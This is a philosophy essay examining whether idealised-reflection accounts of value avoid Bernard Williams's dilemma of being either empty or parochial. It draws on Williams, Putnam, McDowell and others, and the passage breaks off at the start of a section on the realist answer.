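# Whether Idealised-Reflection Standards for Values Escape the Empty-or-Parochial Dilemma

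## What is an idealised-reflection standard, and what is the dilemma it faces?

An idealised-reflection standard is a theory on which what is valuable depends on the attitudes someone would have if their thinking were improved in a specified way. They might be fully informed, be impartial between the people affected, or have judgements and desires that fit together. Such theories belong to metaethics, the study of what ethical claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. They mostly attract philosophers who doubt that values exist independently of what anyone cares about but still want to allow that people can care about the wrong things.

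Nir Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, traces one version of the idealised-reflection standard to the eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Adam Smith, who took the reactions of a suitably placed spectator as the standard for moral judgement. Another version concerns a person's own good. David Sobel, in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), traces its inspiration to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. Under this test, if a person who is fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option is better for her. Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton developed or endorsed accounts of this kind.

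A dilemma from the work of the English philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) casts doubt on all idealised-reflection standards. Either the description of ideal reflection contains too little to select any values, or it contains a particular outlook that other people need not share.

### Why actual attitudes are not enough

The simplest view that ties value to attitudes involves no idealising. It says that an act is wrong for you if and only if you disapprove of it. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a short blog essay, gives the standard objection that nobody could then be mistaken about what is wrong for them, so there would be no moral progress and no point in reflecting. A determined relativist might accept all that, but the same problem arises in cases where hardly anyone would treat the attitude as beyond criticism.

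Williams supplied the best known of these in *Internal and external reasons*, a paper in his 1981 collection *Moral Luck*. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. Williams says the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although one could argue that he does, because his desire and belief together explain why he reaches for the bottle. On Williams's account, a desire gives no reason for an action if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the action would satisfy it. If the man wants to drink what is in this bottle, he wants that only because he mistakes it for gin, and if he wants gin, drinking this won't get him any. He is still behaving rationally relative to his false belief.

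Williams was writing about reasons for action, not value, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) stresses that his official claim gives only a necessary condition for having a reason. He did not propose that a thing's value consists in what the man would want if he knew more. But his example also applies to value, because anyone who bases the man's good on his wants needs some way to deny that the petrol is good for him. The obvious way is to ask what he would want if he knew what was in the bottle.

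This case is easy, though, because the man's only mistake is about a bottle, and correcting it doesn't change his desire for gin. Sobel's examples go further. A woman is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. Someone else has no desire to eat pineapple but would love it if he tried it. He may have no false beliefs about pineapple, but he lacks a desire that experience would produce.

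Williams allowed for changes of this sort too. He pointed out that a person who imagines an outcome more concretely may lose the desire for it, or gain a new one, and he thought there were "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". He was happy for talk of reasons to be vague to that extent. This vagueness is a bigger problem for a theory that identifies value with wherever reflection leads, because the theory has to include some way of telling which changes count as corrections. If a banker spends a month in a monastery and comes out no longer wanting to be a banker, he may have learned something about banking, or he may simply have converted.

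### The three parts of a standard

Every idealised-reflection standard needs three parts. The *starting attitudes* are the desires, judgements and commitments to be improved. The *idealisation procedure* is the information, corrections, abilities and steps of reasoning that lead from the actual attitudes to the ideal ones. The *verdict rule* turns the resulting attitudes into a claim about what is valuable. In the petrol case, the man's starting attitudes include a desire for gin and a desire to drink from this bottle. The procedure replaces his false belief that the bottle contains gin with the true belief that it contains petrol. The rule might be that drinking from the bottle is good for him only if he would still want to after that correction.

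Philosophers often leave one or more of these open when they state their theories. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis deliberately began with a schema on which a thing of the right kind is a value if and only if we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. He then listed the questions the schema leaves open: which attitude valuing is, which kinds of thing can be values, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are. The question about conditions belongs to the procedure. The answer to the question about "we" determines both whose attitudes go in at the start and whose agreement the verdict requires.

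The verdict rule tends to get the least attention, but it makes a large difference. Roderick Firth's 1952 formula, which Ben-Moshe quotes, is that an ethical term applies to a thing if "any ideal observer" would react to it in a certain way. This rule requires unanimity, so one dissenting ideal observer is enough to block the verdict. A theory of personal good typically has a much more permissive rule, on which something is good for Anna if an improved Anna would want it for the actual Anna, whatever anybody else would want. Suppose that two people go through the same procedure and only one of them ends up favouring a life of adventure. The unanimity rule would not endorse adventure, while the personal rule would count it as good for the person who favours it, even though their reflection is the same in both cases.

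### Evidence of value, or its source

Lewis's "if and only if" can be read in two ways. On the *evidential reading*, ideal attitudes are a sign of values that exist independently of them. Well-informed and impartial people approve of kindness because it is good and they are well placed to notice. On the *constitutive reading*, kindness is good because such people would approve of it. Sobel draws this distinction by saying that, on a subjective account of well-being, the right sort of desire grounds the facts about a person's good and does not merely track them.

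He quotes a comparison from David Enoch, a critic of the constitutive reading. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to charge your watch's battery and have the mechanism cleaned, because there is a correct time for the watch to get right or wrong. If whatever the watch showed *made* it that time, the watch would always be correct and you would lose this reason to maintain it. Enoch used the comparison to ask why anyone who holds the constitutive reading should idealise at all. It also shows where a standard's content comes from on each reading, which the dilemma depends on.

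On the evidential reading, a thin description of ideal reflection is enough. It can even define a good judge as whoever reliably detects what is valuable. That gives little practical help, but it isn't vacuous, because the independent values settle what the description leaves out. On the constitutive reading, nothing outside the standard can settle this. The content of the verdicts must come from the starting attitudes, the procedure and the verdict rule, so if these leave a question open, there is no further fact about what is valuable that could answer it.

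Defenders of the evidential reading have to show that independent values exist and that their favoured way of reflecting detects them. A person from another culture may well doubt the second claim, but that would be a doubt about whether the method is reliable. If there are independent values, one party to the dispute can be right even when neither can prove it. The dilemma therefore applies mainly to constitutive theories, and the rest of the discussion concerns those unless otherwise noted.

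### The dilemma in plain words

Suppose an ideal reflector must have true beliefs and consistent desires. A scholar and a politician could both meet that requirement, know exactly what each other's lives are like, and still prefer their own, so the standard doesn't settle whether a quiet life of study is better than an active life in politics. If the reflector must also be calm and detached, the standard probably favours the scholar. But the politician can reply that calm detachment is a scholar's idea of thinking well, and it's hard to see what fact she has got wrong.

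Put as an argument, it goes like this:

1. On the constitutive reading, all the content of a standard's verdicts comes from its starting attitudes, its idealisation procedure and its verdict rule.
2. A theorist can fill in these parts using only requirements that people would have to accept whatever they valued, such as true belief and consistency, or can add something more.
3. Requirements of the neutral kind are too weak to select any values, so a standard that contains nothing else is empty.
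4. Anything more comes from some particular outlook, and people who don't share that outlook can reject it without making a mistake, so the standard is parochial.

The argument depends most on steps 3 and 4, and neither is obvious. Someone might object to step 3 that knowledge and consistency would eventually lead everyone to much the same values, wherever they started, or that merely being able to deliberate and act already commits a person to certain values. The examples of the scholar and the politician don't refute these claims, but they suggest that the claims need an argument. Someone might object to step 4 that a requirement can have real ethical content and still be one that nobody can reject without error. Someone might also accept step 4 but deny that it describes a defect, because a standard for our lives can reasonably be ours.

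### What "empty" covers

A standard is empty if it selects no values, or if it selects them only by presupposing the answer it was supposed to give. The scholar and the politician illustrate the first failure. The second is circularity, and a simple example is "valuable things are the things that a good judge would choose." If a good judge is just someone who chooses valuable things, the formula is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to choose. Ben-Moshe accepts that his own constitutive theory must avoid this circularity, so he cannot define the ideal conditions as those under which people get the right results.

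Few philosophers break that rule openly, but it is easier to break with words like "unbiased", "mature" or "reasonable". If a parent would rather save her own child than two strangers, deciding whether that preference is a bias for the procedure to remove requires a view on whether partiality towards one's children is a mistake, which may be the question at issue. A rough test of a condition is whether we could find out that a person meets it without first settling the ethical question that the standard is meant to decide. "Knows what is in the bottle" easily passes this test, but "is free of bias" often does not.

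A theorist can always remove the circularity by specifying what a good judge is like, for instance by saying how compassionate a good judge is. This gives the standard content, but it also favours people who already value compassion to that degree, so the objection changes from emptiness to parochialism. Sorting theories permanently into empty and parochial ones is therefore a little misleading, because the same theory can look empty when its author states it in general terms and parochial when the author fills in the details.

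Whether a standard is empty also depends on the question, so anyone who calls one empty needs to say which verdicts it fails to give. Given that the man wants gin, even a very thin standard, one that corrects only false beliefs, gives a clear verdict on whether he should drink the petrol. But it may give no verdict on whether study is better than politics, or on how much a stranger's suffering should count.

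### What "parochial" covers

People call a standard "parochial" because of its origin, its scope or its authority. A standard is local in *origin* if it arose in a particular society or tradition. It is local in *scope* if its verdicts apply only to some people. It is local in *authority* if people who don't share the outlook it comes from could reject it without error. Only local authority makes a standard parochial in the sense relevant to the dilemma.

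A claim about what is good for Anna applies only to Anna, and that limited scope is not a fault. It becomes a problem for theories that set out to explain what is valuable for everyone. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* describes a closely related choice. Suppose that being a value consists in being disposed to produce a certain response in us, and that people respond differently. If a value has to produce the response in everybody, there may be no values. If each person's responses count separately, things are values only for particular people, and nothing is simply a value. The paper proposes developing the theory in a relativist form. This problem arises only if people's dispositions differ. Williams's dilemma is about what a theorist can put into the description of ideal conditions, so it arises before anyone has checked how people would respond under them.

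A standard can have universal scope without having authority over everyone it covers. A missionary may apply his standard to the entire human race, while the people he condemns make no error in rejecting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Williams raised a worry about authority when he criticised philosophers who tried to derive the structure of morality from the meanings of words like "ought" and "good". Even if they had analysed our moral language correctly, they would still need to explain why it has authority over other societies and, if it doesn't, why it has authority over ours.

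The fact that an idea arose in one place doesn't by itself show that it holds only there. The germ theory of disease took shape largely in nineteenth-century European laboratories, and it is true of infections everywhere. But germ theory has independent facts to match, which a constitutive theory of value does without, so an ethical example is more useful. Ben-Moshe provides one from Adam Smith. People grow up judging their neighbours and being judged by them. They notice that these actual spectators are often misinformed or have a personal stake, and because they want to deserve praise as well as receive it, they imagine a spectator who is informed and impartial. At this stage the imagined spectator may only be applying the society's own norms fairly. In a slave-owning society, "everyone concerned" might mean the other slave owners. But the spectator can go on to count everyone an action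 affects, and will then condemn slavery, even though the standard grew out of that society's own habits of praise and blame.

This is a good reason not to dismiss a standard because of where it came from. It is less clear whether it gives the wider standard authority over the slave owner. Ben-Moshe argues that restricting "everyone concerned" to people like oneself is arbitrary. That seems right about slavery, partly because its defenders so often relied on false beliefs about the people they enslaved. Other disputes about who counts are harder to trace to factual errors. Some people would extend "everyone concerned" to animals, and others to the dead, and each group can accuse the rest of drawing an arbitrary line.

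## Where does Williams make the argument, and how does it run?

Williams (1985), in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, sets out a dilemma of this form about the physical world, not about values. He attributes it to the American philosopher Richard Rorty and others, and he thinks it has an answer. Readers have to reconstruct the version about values from several passages. The dilemma about the physical world is a useful place to start because Williams's answer to it suggests what a defender of an idealised-reflection standard would need to find.

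### The dilemma about "the world"

In Chapter 8 of the book, Williams contrasts science with ethics by asking what would best explain agreement in each. People might come to agree in either, and he isn't predicting that they will agree in only one. A. W. Moore, in his commentary in the 2006 edition, uses the example of oxygen. If people agree about what oxygen is like, the explanation can be that they have discovered what it is like. Williams thinks that agreement on general ethical questions could not have that kind of explanation, even if everyone on earth came to agree. In *Realism and the Absolute Conception* (2009), Moore argues that we should understand Williams's opposition to realism about ethics through this contrast with his realism about science.

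The contrast would collapse if "they agree because that is how the world is" were no explanation in science either. Rorty thought it was not an explanation. He was willing to say that physics gives better descriptions of what was already there, but he took this to reflect only how we tell the history of science. We find it easy to describe moral codes and literary tastes changing while the universe stays the same, and hard to describe the reverse.

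Williams makes two replies. The first is that Rorty needs to explain why one story is so much easier to tell. Rorty hints at a cultural explanation when he says that this is so "at least in the West", but any such explanation would presumably describe human beings appearing in a physical world that already existed and developing their cultures there. The second is that Rorty's position is self-defeating. If convenience is all that matters, and it is overwhelmingly convenient to say that science describes a world already there, then Rorty should say so too, without qualification. By insisting that this is *only* convenient, he seems to be judging human ways of talking from outside them, which Williams thinks nobody can do. The first reply is harder to answer than the second. I doubt that the second is decisive, since Rorty could say that he is recommending a new way of talking and not reporting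 from outside the old one.

The dilemma itself doesn't depend on how anyone tells the history of science, and Williams considers it the more effective objection. It concerns the claim that the world shapes our beliefs. If we describe the world using our present beliefs, as a place with stars, people, grass and tables, the claim is true but tells us very little, for instance that grass affects our beliefs about grass. If we instead mean the world as it is before anyone describes it, which every system of belief is meant to represent, we can't say what it is like, because anything we said would be a description. Either way, appealing to "the world" doesn't explain why inquirers agree.

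### The earlier version

Williams had raised much the same problem in *Descartes: The Project of Pure Enquiry* (1978), without attributing it to an opponent. He reached it by asking what knowledge requires. Knowledge, he thought, is of something that is there anyway, whether or not anyone knows about it. Two people might correctly predict the planets' movements using different but geometrically equivalent systems. If both have knowledge, there must be some account of how their systems relate to each other and to the same planets.

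That account is itself a representation, with its own concepts and assumptions, so we can ask how it relates to other representations that might have an equal claim to be knowledge. Repeating this question leads us to the idea of a conception of reality that would make sense of all the others. Williams called this the *absolute conception* and argued that if knowledge is possible, it seems this conception must be too.

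He then asked what the conception could contain. If we specify it only as whatever all these representations represent, it is empty and gives us no way to compare them. If we specify it as a definite picture of the world, a critic can say that this picture is just another of our own representations and that we are not entitled to rank it above the rest.

The empty side of the dilemma is the same in both books, but the other side is different. In 1985 Williams objects that describing the world in our own terms merely repeats what we already believe, while in 1978 he objects that the description is only ours. The 1978 objection is the one that carries over to values, because a standard of value can be informative, even surprising, and still be only ours. The 1978 passage is therefore the better model for the empty-or-parochial dilemma, although the 1985 passage is the usual place to look for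 the structure.

### Using some of our beliefs and not others

Williams answers the dilemma by proposing that we use only some of our representations in our description of the world. The dilemma assumes that we must either include all of them or leave them all out.

We decide which beliefs to keep by looking first at how a belief represents its subject, rather than at what the subject is. The belief that a lawn is green and a belief about which wavelengths it reflects are about the same lawn, but the first uses a concept that depends on having eyes like ours. We keep the beliefs that are as independent as possible of our perspective and its peculiarities. The resulting picture is the absolute conception, which Williams now describes as a conception of the world that any investigators might reach, even if they were very different from us.

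We can leave the greenness of grass out of this picture without denying that grass is green, and Williams accepts that we know it is. He also thought that physicists need human concepts to describe the world. In 1978 he said that all our concepts are ours, including those of physics, but that some of them are not *peculiarly* ours.

The critic can still say that the chosen picture is just another local one. To answer this, Williams relies on the conception's explanatory task. It should help explain how the more local views of the world arise and how the conception itself came to exist. Hilary Putnam, in the lecture *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, illustrates the idea with optics. When Elmer looks down from a hilltop, Ermintrude looks tiny to him, and he looks tiny to her. A description of their sizes and positions, together with the laws of optics, explains both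 appearances, and both of them can accept it. Similarly, facts about light and eyes might explain why a surface looks green to us and not to some other animal.

The explanatory task also rules out simply keeping whatever beliefs very different observers happen to share. In the 1978 book, Williams compared the result of doing so to a "cosmic United Nations resolution". The shared beliefs might be very few, and even if there were many, we would have no reason to think them closer to the truth than the beliefs left out. The absolute conception has a better claim because it helps us explain those other beliefs, including the mistaken ones.

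Williams admitted that nobody had completed these explanations, and that some of them might have to use concepts from a particular perspective. The things to be explained include beliefs, theories and cultures, and it's doubtful that anyone could describe these adequately in the vocabulary of physics. In 1985 he held that the absolute conception would help to explain to *us* how we can grasp it, but might not explain this to alien investigators.

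Putnam objects to Williams's absolute conception in his *Reply to Bernard Williams' 'philosophy as a humanistic discipline'* (2001). He argues that Williams defines absoluteness in terms of convergence, which is a semantic notion (one to do with meaning and truth), so at least one semantic notion would have to be absolute. But Williams concedes that semantic notions are not reducible to physical ones, and the absolute conception is meant to use only "primary qualities", such as extension, mass and charge.

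Williams could reply that we can use a local notion to talk about a conception whose contents aren't local, much as someone can use English to describe a theorem that has nothing to do with English. This helps, but I don't think it removes the problem. Whether alien physicists had reached our physics would depend on how we translated them, and Williams needs their agreement with us to be more than a product of our translation. If Putnam is right, physics may be only ours as well, and it would be odd to treat this as a special failing of ethics, but it doesn't follow that idealised-reflection standards are safe.

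### Assembling the version about values

Williams criticises several ideal standards in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, one at a time. His discussion of contractualism comes closest to a two-sided argument. Contractualists base ethics on agreements that informed people could reach without coercion. If these people all belong to one society, they can draw on shared intuitions. As the theorist extends the agreement to more distant people, and eventually to every rational agent, the parties share fewer intuitions. In the end the only guide is what any rational agent as such would have to reject, which Williams thinks is very indeterminate. Beings who share only a need to live might agree on a sort of non-aggression treaty, but that would leave most questions about how to live together unanswered.

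Williams concludes of contractualism that "If applied too widely, it does not give any, or enough, results". Applying it too narrowly raises the question of what special conditions make it appropriate. This is close to the empty-or-parochial dilemma, but it concerns one theory, and the narrow side is milder than a charge of parochialism. A society might meet the special conditions, and contractualism could then suit it quite well.

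Other parts of the argument are scattered through the book. Williams says that an impartial and informed observer with no further motivation would have no reason to choose anything. He doubts that people can examine all their dispositions from outside without tacitly relying on a more familiar picture of the world. He also thinks that the various forms of human excellence don't all fit together, so any determinate ethical outlook will be "some kind of specialization of human possibilities".

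Here is the argument that these passages suggest, with a note of which steps are his:

1. A constitutive standard has no source of content outside its own three parts. *Supplied.* Williams doesn't discuss constitutive theories as a group.
2. Whatever goes into those parts is either something that every reflective agent must accept or something that belongs to a more particular outlook. *Supplied*, although Williams's discussion of contractualism relies on a similar contrast.
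3. The things that every reflective agent must accept select no values, or far too few. *Stated of particular theories.* Williams says this about contractualism in its widest form and about the merely impartial observer, but the generalisation is supplied.
4. Any outlook definite enough to select values develops some human possibilities at the expense of others. *Stated.*
5. Ethics has no counterpart of the absolute conception, so we can't vindicate an outlook by showing that reflective people would converge on it because it is true. *Largely stated.* Williams writes of such a convergence on ethical truths, "I see no hope for it", but he doesn't use the point to attack ideal standards in general.
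6. If an outlook is particular in this way and nothing of that kind vindicates it, people who don't share it can reject it without error. *Supplied.*
7. So an idealised-reflection standard is either empty or parochial. *Supplied.*

The sixth step goes furthest beyond what Williams wrote. He says that your ethical beliefs could be reasonable while other people held beliefs you deplored but could not show to be inconsistent or factually wrong. This is a claim about what can happen, but the reconstruction requires it to be true of every definite outlook. He also thought some opposing positions are irrational, and gave racism as an example. Someone can accept everything he says about these cases and still deny that *all* disagreement with a definite outlook is free of error.

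### Do the two sides cover every case?

Williams escaped the dilemma about the world by showing that we can use some of our representations, rather than all or none. Whether the reconstruction allows a similar third option depends on what it means to say that a reflective agent "must accept" something.

Suppose it means that every reflective agent would in fact accept it. Then the two options in step 2 cover every case, since either all reflective agents would accept a given requirement or some would not. But on this reading it is no great fault for a requirement to be particular, because a careful thinker might fail to accept a requirement and be wrong, just as a careful scientist can reject a true theory.

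Alternatively, suppose "must accept" means that nobody could reject the requirement without error. The options still cover everything, and a standard that uses any other requirement really is parochial, at least if the requirement affects the verdict. But the claim that neutral materials select too little becomes much harder to defend. It now means that everything nobody can reject without error is too thin to select values. The fact that little follows from knowledge and impartiality doesn't establish this, because there might be richer requirements that are just as binding. So the argument can have an obvious claim about emptiness or a damaging charge of parochialism, but it is hard to find one reading of "must accept" that gives it both.

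A requirement could also apply beyond one local outlook but not to every possible agent. It might bind all human beings because of needs and motives we share, without binding intelligent aliens. Williams takes this possibility seriously. He says that grounding ethics in facts about human nature is the only intelligible form of ethical objectivity at the reflective level, but he doubts whether it would settle enough. Any ethical life includes restraints on killing, injury and lying, but these can take very different forms, and Aristotle's list of virtues differs a good deal from any we would draw up now.

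This gives some reason to expect that human nature won't single out one complete way of life, though it may still settle some questions about how to live. A standard based on human nature might rule out casual killing without settling whether the scholar or the politician has chosen the better life. It would be misleading to call that standard empty, or to call its ban on casual killing parochial merely because aliens might not need one.

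### Does the argument need the claim about the absolute conception?

Without step 5 or a replacement, the argument is incomplete. A defender of an idealised-reflection standard could copy Williams's answer about the world and say that she is using only those of our ethical beliefs that depend least on our particular perspective. Someone who thinks that such a selection works in physics would need to explain why it fails in ethics.

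Defenders of constitutive theories already do without independent values, so they can accept Williams's claim that there is no ethical absolute conception. That claim is therefore not quite the right premise for an argument against their theories. It matters more on the evidential reading, where reflective people might agree because they have discovered what is valuable.

A constitutive theorist can still hope that some ethical content binds everyone without resting on independent facts, for instance because anyone who deliberates is committed to it. People who reject it would then be mistaken, but not about such facts. To rule this out, the argument needs the wider premise that *nothing* gives a definite ethical outlook authority over people who don't share it, whether independent facts, human nature or the requirements of reasoning.

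Williams argues against several of these sources. For example, he rejects a comparison with mathematics because every consistent piece of mathematics can belong to the one subject, while consistent bodies of ethical thought can conflict with each other. That is a good reason to think that consistency won't settle which values to have, but it doesn't rule out other requirements. To reach the general conclusion, he would need either an argument that covers every possible source of authority or enough separate failures to make success look unlikely.

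## Could values have the way out that Williams finds for science?

Williams's answer to the dilemma about the world relies on inquirers agreeing because of what the world is like. If ideal reflectors could agree about values for the same sort of reason, a theorist could describe ideal reflection as whatever leads people to that agreement, and nobody could dismiss the result as local. Williams thinks ethics can't have this kind of agreement, even if everyone came to share an ethical outlook.

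His claim is about what would best explain the agreement. Later in the book he imagines Martians who threaten to destroy our planet unless we agree on a form of ethical life. Within a couple of generations we might all hold the same ethical beliefs, and the threat would explain why. Trade or migration could also produce agreement without the truth of the beliefs playing any part. By contrast, when chemists in different countries agree about a liquid's boiling point, the liquid is part of the explanation, because they would have recorded another figure if it had boiled at another temperature. Facts about the liquid also help to explain why a chemist with a contaminated sample got the wrong answer. Williams thinks that ethics has no comparable theory of error. We explain ethical beliefs that we reject by describing the history, upbringing and interests of the people who hold them, and someone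 could explain our own beliefs in the same way.

### Ethical concepts that describe

An obvious objection is that people often do agree about ethical matters because of how things are. If three people watch a man torment a dog and all call him cruel, what he did explains why they agree. Williams takes this objection seriously. He calls concepts like cruelty *thick concepts*, ethical concepts with substantial descriptive content. His own examples include cowardice, lying, brutality and gratitude. What happens in the world determines whether such a concept applies, and when it does, it often gives someone a reason to act.

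Prescriptivists such as R. M. Hare explained this by dividing the word's meaning in two. On their view, to call an act "cruel" is to say that it has certain neutral features and also to condemn it. The three witnesses would then be agreeing about the neutral features, and someone else could agree about those without condemning the act.

John McDowell argued in the late 1970s that thick concepts can't be separated into a neutral description and an evaluation, and Putnam reports the argument in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*. Suppose someone learns "cruel" merely as a label for certain neutral features. He will recognise torture as cruel, but he will be baffled when people describe an apparently kind act as a subtle form of cruelty, or deny that a painful act was cruel in the circumstances. To apply the word to new cases, he has to understand, at least in imagination,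 what its users care about. Williams accepts the argument, so he can't dismiss agreement about cruelty as agreement about neutral facts.

To find out how much this concedes, Williams imagines a "hypertraditional" society, in which everyone uses the same thick concepts and hardly anybody reflects on them. Putnam adds an inhabitant, Elder Jones, who says that a woman called Matilda is not chaste. On the usual accounts of knowledge, to know this Jones must believe it, it must be true, and it must be no accident that his belief is true. Someone who sees that a die has come up six meets the last condition because she would have believed it was a four if it had come up four. Jones can meet it too, because he would withdraw what he said if he learned that the rumours about Matilda were false. So if judgements like his can be true, he can have ethical knowledge.

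The difficulty is whether statements that use words like "chaste" can be true. Suppose an elder says that Matilda is unchaste, and an anthropologist understands exactly how the villagers use the word but doesn't share the ideal behind it. She won't say in her own voice that Matilda is unchaste. It may seem that she therefore can't call the elder's statement true, because anyone who calls a statement true should be willing to assert it.

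Williams answers with an example from school slang. Pupils call one of the school buildings "Weeds", and only pupils may use the name. An outsider can't properly say "Robertson is at Weeds", but if a pupil says it, she can report that what he said was true. Williams admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the outsider has another name for the building, while the anthropologist has no neutral term for exactly the things that the villagers call unchaste. The example still shows that you can recognise that a statement is true even if you can't make it yourself. In his *Reply to Simon Blackburn* (1986), Williams calls the anthropologist's position the "ethnographic stance". She understands a way of life from the inside and also knows that there are alternatives to it.

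### What reflection does to the villagers' knowledge

The elder's statement might still be false because of something it implies. If a villager says that a spell killed a cow, he is making a claim about causes, and outsiders can reject it no matter how carefully he followed the local rules for detecting spells. The elder may similarly imply that it is right to judge women by their chastity, and that may be false.

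Williams says that whether the villagers have ethical knowledge depends on how we understand what they are doing. On an *objectivist* model, they are trying in their local way to discover the truth about values, as we are. Their judgements therefore have general implications that they have never considered and that probably wouldn't survive examination, so they have little or no ethical knowledge. On a *nonobjectivist* model, their judgements are part of a way of living and don't answer questions that nobody there has asked, so the villagers can have a good deal of ethical knowledge.

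Williams prefers the nonobjectivist model, which leads him to conclude that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge. Once the villagers ask whether chastity is a good way to judge people, some of them may no longer be able to use the concept. They then can't make the judgements they used to make with it, although those judgements haven't become false and the villagers did once know them. They will probably turn to more abstract concepts such as "right", but Williams thinks that facts about the world don't guide the use of these concepts in the same way, so the villagers don't gain new ethical knowledge to replace the old. Reflection may still help them understand themselves and their history better, and he thinks that any attempt to suppress it for the sake of traditional knowledge would be disastrous.

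If he is right, idealised-reflection standards have a problem, because the villagers agree by sharing certain concepts that ideal reflection might remove. A theorist could include the concepts in the starting attitudes and forbid the procedure to remove them. But she would then need to defend choosing chastity over some other concept, and she couldn't do so by pointing out that everyone who uses the concept agrees about Matilda.

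But the example doesn't establish the nonobjectivist model. Williams says that we can't choose between the models without a more general account of how practice and reflection are related. Putnam rejects the claim that the villagers' judgements imply nothing about right and wrong, and some cases support him. If the elder has Matilda punished for being unchaste, it is hard to believe that he doesn't think the punishment is justified, even if his language has no word for "justified". In his reply to Blackburn, Williams conceded that he had not adequately explored how thick concepts relate to abstract ones.

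### Are values like colours?

Someone might accept all of this and say that values are no worse off than colours, since the absolute conception leaves out the greenness of grass and we still know that grass is green. Williams replies that the explanation of our colour judgements also justifies them. It shows how eyes like ours give us reliable information about the surfaces around us, so we can learn how colour vision works and go on making the same judgements. An explanation of why the villagers prize chastity might show that the concept helps them find their way around their social world, but almost any society's concepts do that for the people who live in it. When the villagers reflect, they want to know whether theirs is a good way to live compared with others, and this explanation doesn't answer that question.

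McDowell also thought that values differ from colours, but he drew a different lesson. In "Values and Secondary Qualities" (1985), he pointed out that a red thing causes a certain experience, while an admirable thing *merits* admiration. He compared values with danger. We often make sense of a person's fear by seeing that what she faced merited it, and we couldn't do this if we denied that anything merits fear. Similarly, explaining why people came to condemn slavery might require saying that slavery deserved it.

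This gives ethics a kind of explanation that Williams seems to overlook. Only people who already make the evaluation can offer it, though, and the elder can offer one too, by saying that the villagers despise Matilda's conduct because it deserves contempt. McDowell would not be troubled by this, because he didn't think we could or should justify our values from a standpoint outside them all. But it's a problem for anyone who hopes explaining agreement will help decide between the elder's outlook and ours.

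In *Ethics Beyond the Limits*, a 2019 collection of essays on Williams's book, Simon Blackburn suggests that explanations can justify ethical practices after all. He draws on Hume's accounts of how practices such as property and promising arise. These accounts explain the practices by showing how they protect people from insecurity, violence and chaos. Anyone would want to avoid those things, so the accounts also give us a reason to keep the practices. Matthieu Queloz, who discusses Blackburn's argument in his 2023 review of the collection, points out that Williams himself later used this sort of explanation to defend the value of truth.

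Blackburn's examples show that Williams drew the contrast with colour too sharply. But they only give a reason to have *some* system of property, and a society could keep the peace with either private farms or common land. An explanation that favours one of these will need a further claim about what else matters.

### Putnam's objections

Putnam accepts Williams's account of thick concepts but thinks it undermines Williams's contrast between science and ethics. If description and evaluation are entangled, Putnam argues, we can't treat scientific claims as absolute and ethical claims as belonging to a perspective. His main example in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World* is Aztec human sacrifice. The Aztecs believed that supernatural beings would be angry if the sacrifices stopped. Williams allows us to call this belief false, but holds that moral appraisal is out of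 place when a way of life is so distant that nobody today could adopt it. Putnam asks why we may reject the belief but not the practice, when the two were so closely connected.

This is a good objection to Williams's relativism about distant societies, but it is weaker against his account of agreement. Williams never claimed a clean division between facts and values. He can accept that the sacrifices depended on a factual mistake and still deny that ethical truths would explain a general agreement to condemn them. The example also shows how much a standard that corrects only factual errors can achieve. If the Aztecs killed captives solely to placate the gods, they would lose their reason once they learned that no such gods existed, but people who killed captives because they thought it glorious would keep theirs.

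Putnam also accuses Williams of contradicting himself. Williams says that people in a distant society can make true ethical judgements, yet he seems to say that questions of truth don't arise between their outlook and ours. The natural reply is that the second claim is only about outlooks as wholes. The elder can be right about Matilda even though it's pointless for us to ask whether his whole way of life is right. Putnam thinks this focus on whole outlooks is misleading, because we can, for example, admire the solidarity of the Amish while rejecting their religion. That seems true, and it helps the idealised-reflection theorist, whose procedure could then correct part of an outlook without endorsing or condemning all of it.

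In *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, Williams (2000) responds to the objection that "converge" is itself a semantic notion by distinguishing using words that refer to the world from explaining how they refer. Physicists must use such words, but he sees no reason why the absolute conception should include an account of how they refer. He also denies that a description of the world free of any local perspective would be better than other descriptions. To understand our own activities, we need concepts that come from our culture and history.

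Putnam argues in *Reply to Bernard Williams' ‘philosophy as a humanistic discipline’* that this misses his point. Williams himself had doubted whether there are fully determinate facts about what people believe. Without such facts, whether physicists agree depends on how someone interprets them. Williams's distinction explains why physics can do without a theory of meaning, but it doesn't remove this problem.

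At the end of the reply, Putnam suggests that judgements can be objective without describing anything, and he gives mathematics as an example. This suggestion may help ethics more than his attack on the absolute conception does. If ethical judgements are like that, it doesn't matter that they are missing from the best description of the world.

### Does the argument rule out every kind of rational agreement?

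Jane Heal (1989), in *Ethics and the Absolute Conception*, calls Williams's case "importantly unclear and incomplete" and finds no cogent reason to accept his conclusions. In a note, she points out that Williams distinguishes being real from being objective. A judgement is about something real if its subject exists "out there" and has causal effects on us. On Williams's view, a judgement could fail that test and still be objective, if we could defend the hope that people would rationally converge on a verdict about it. Heal mostly leaves the distinction aside, but says her own concern is whether ethics is objective.

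Williams's distinction points to a gap in his argument from explanation. Someone could agree with Williams that values don't act on us as a boiling liquid acts on a thermometer, and still expect good reasoners to reach the same ethical conclusions. People who follow the proof that there is no largest prime number agree on the result, although prime numbers don't cause anything. Williams's point that consistent ethical outlooks can conflict doesn't rule out similar agreement in ethics, because good reasoners may rely on more than consistency.

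So Heal seems right to call the case incomplete, but the defender of an idealised-reflection standard still has to explain what would make people agree. In mathematics, we can point to the proof. For the scholar and the politician, an ethical theorist would have to identify something comparable that would convince a person who started out preferring the other life.

### The realist answer

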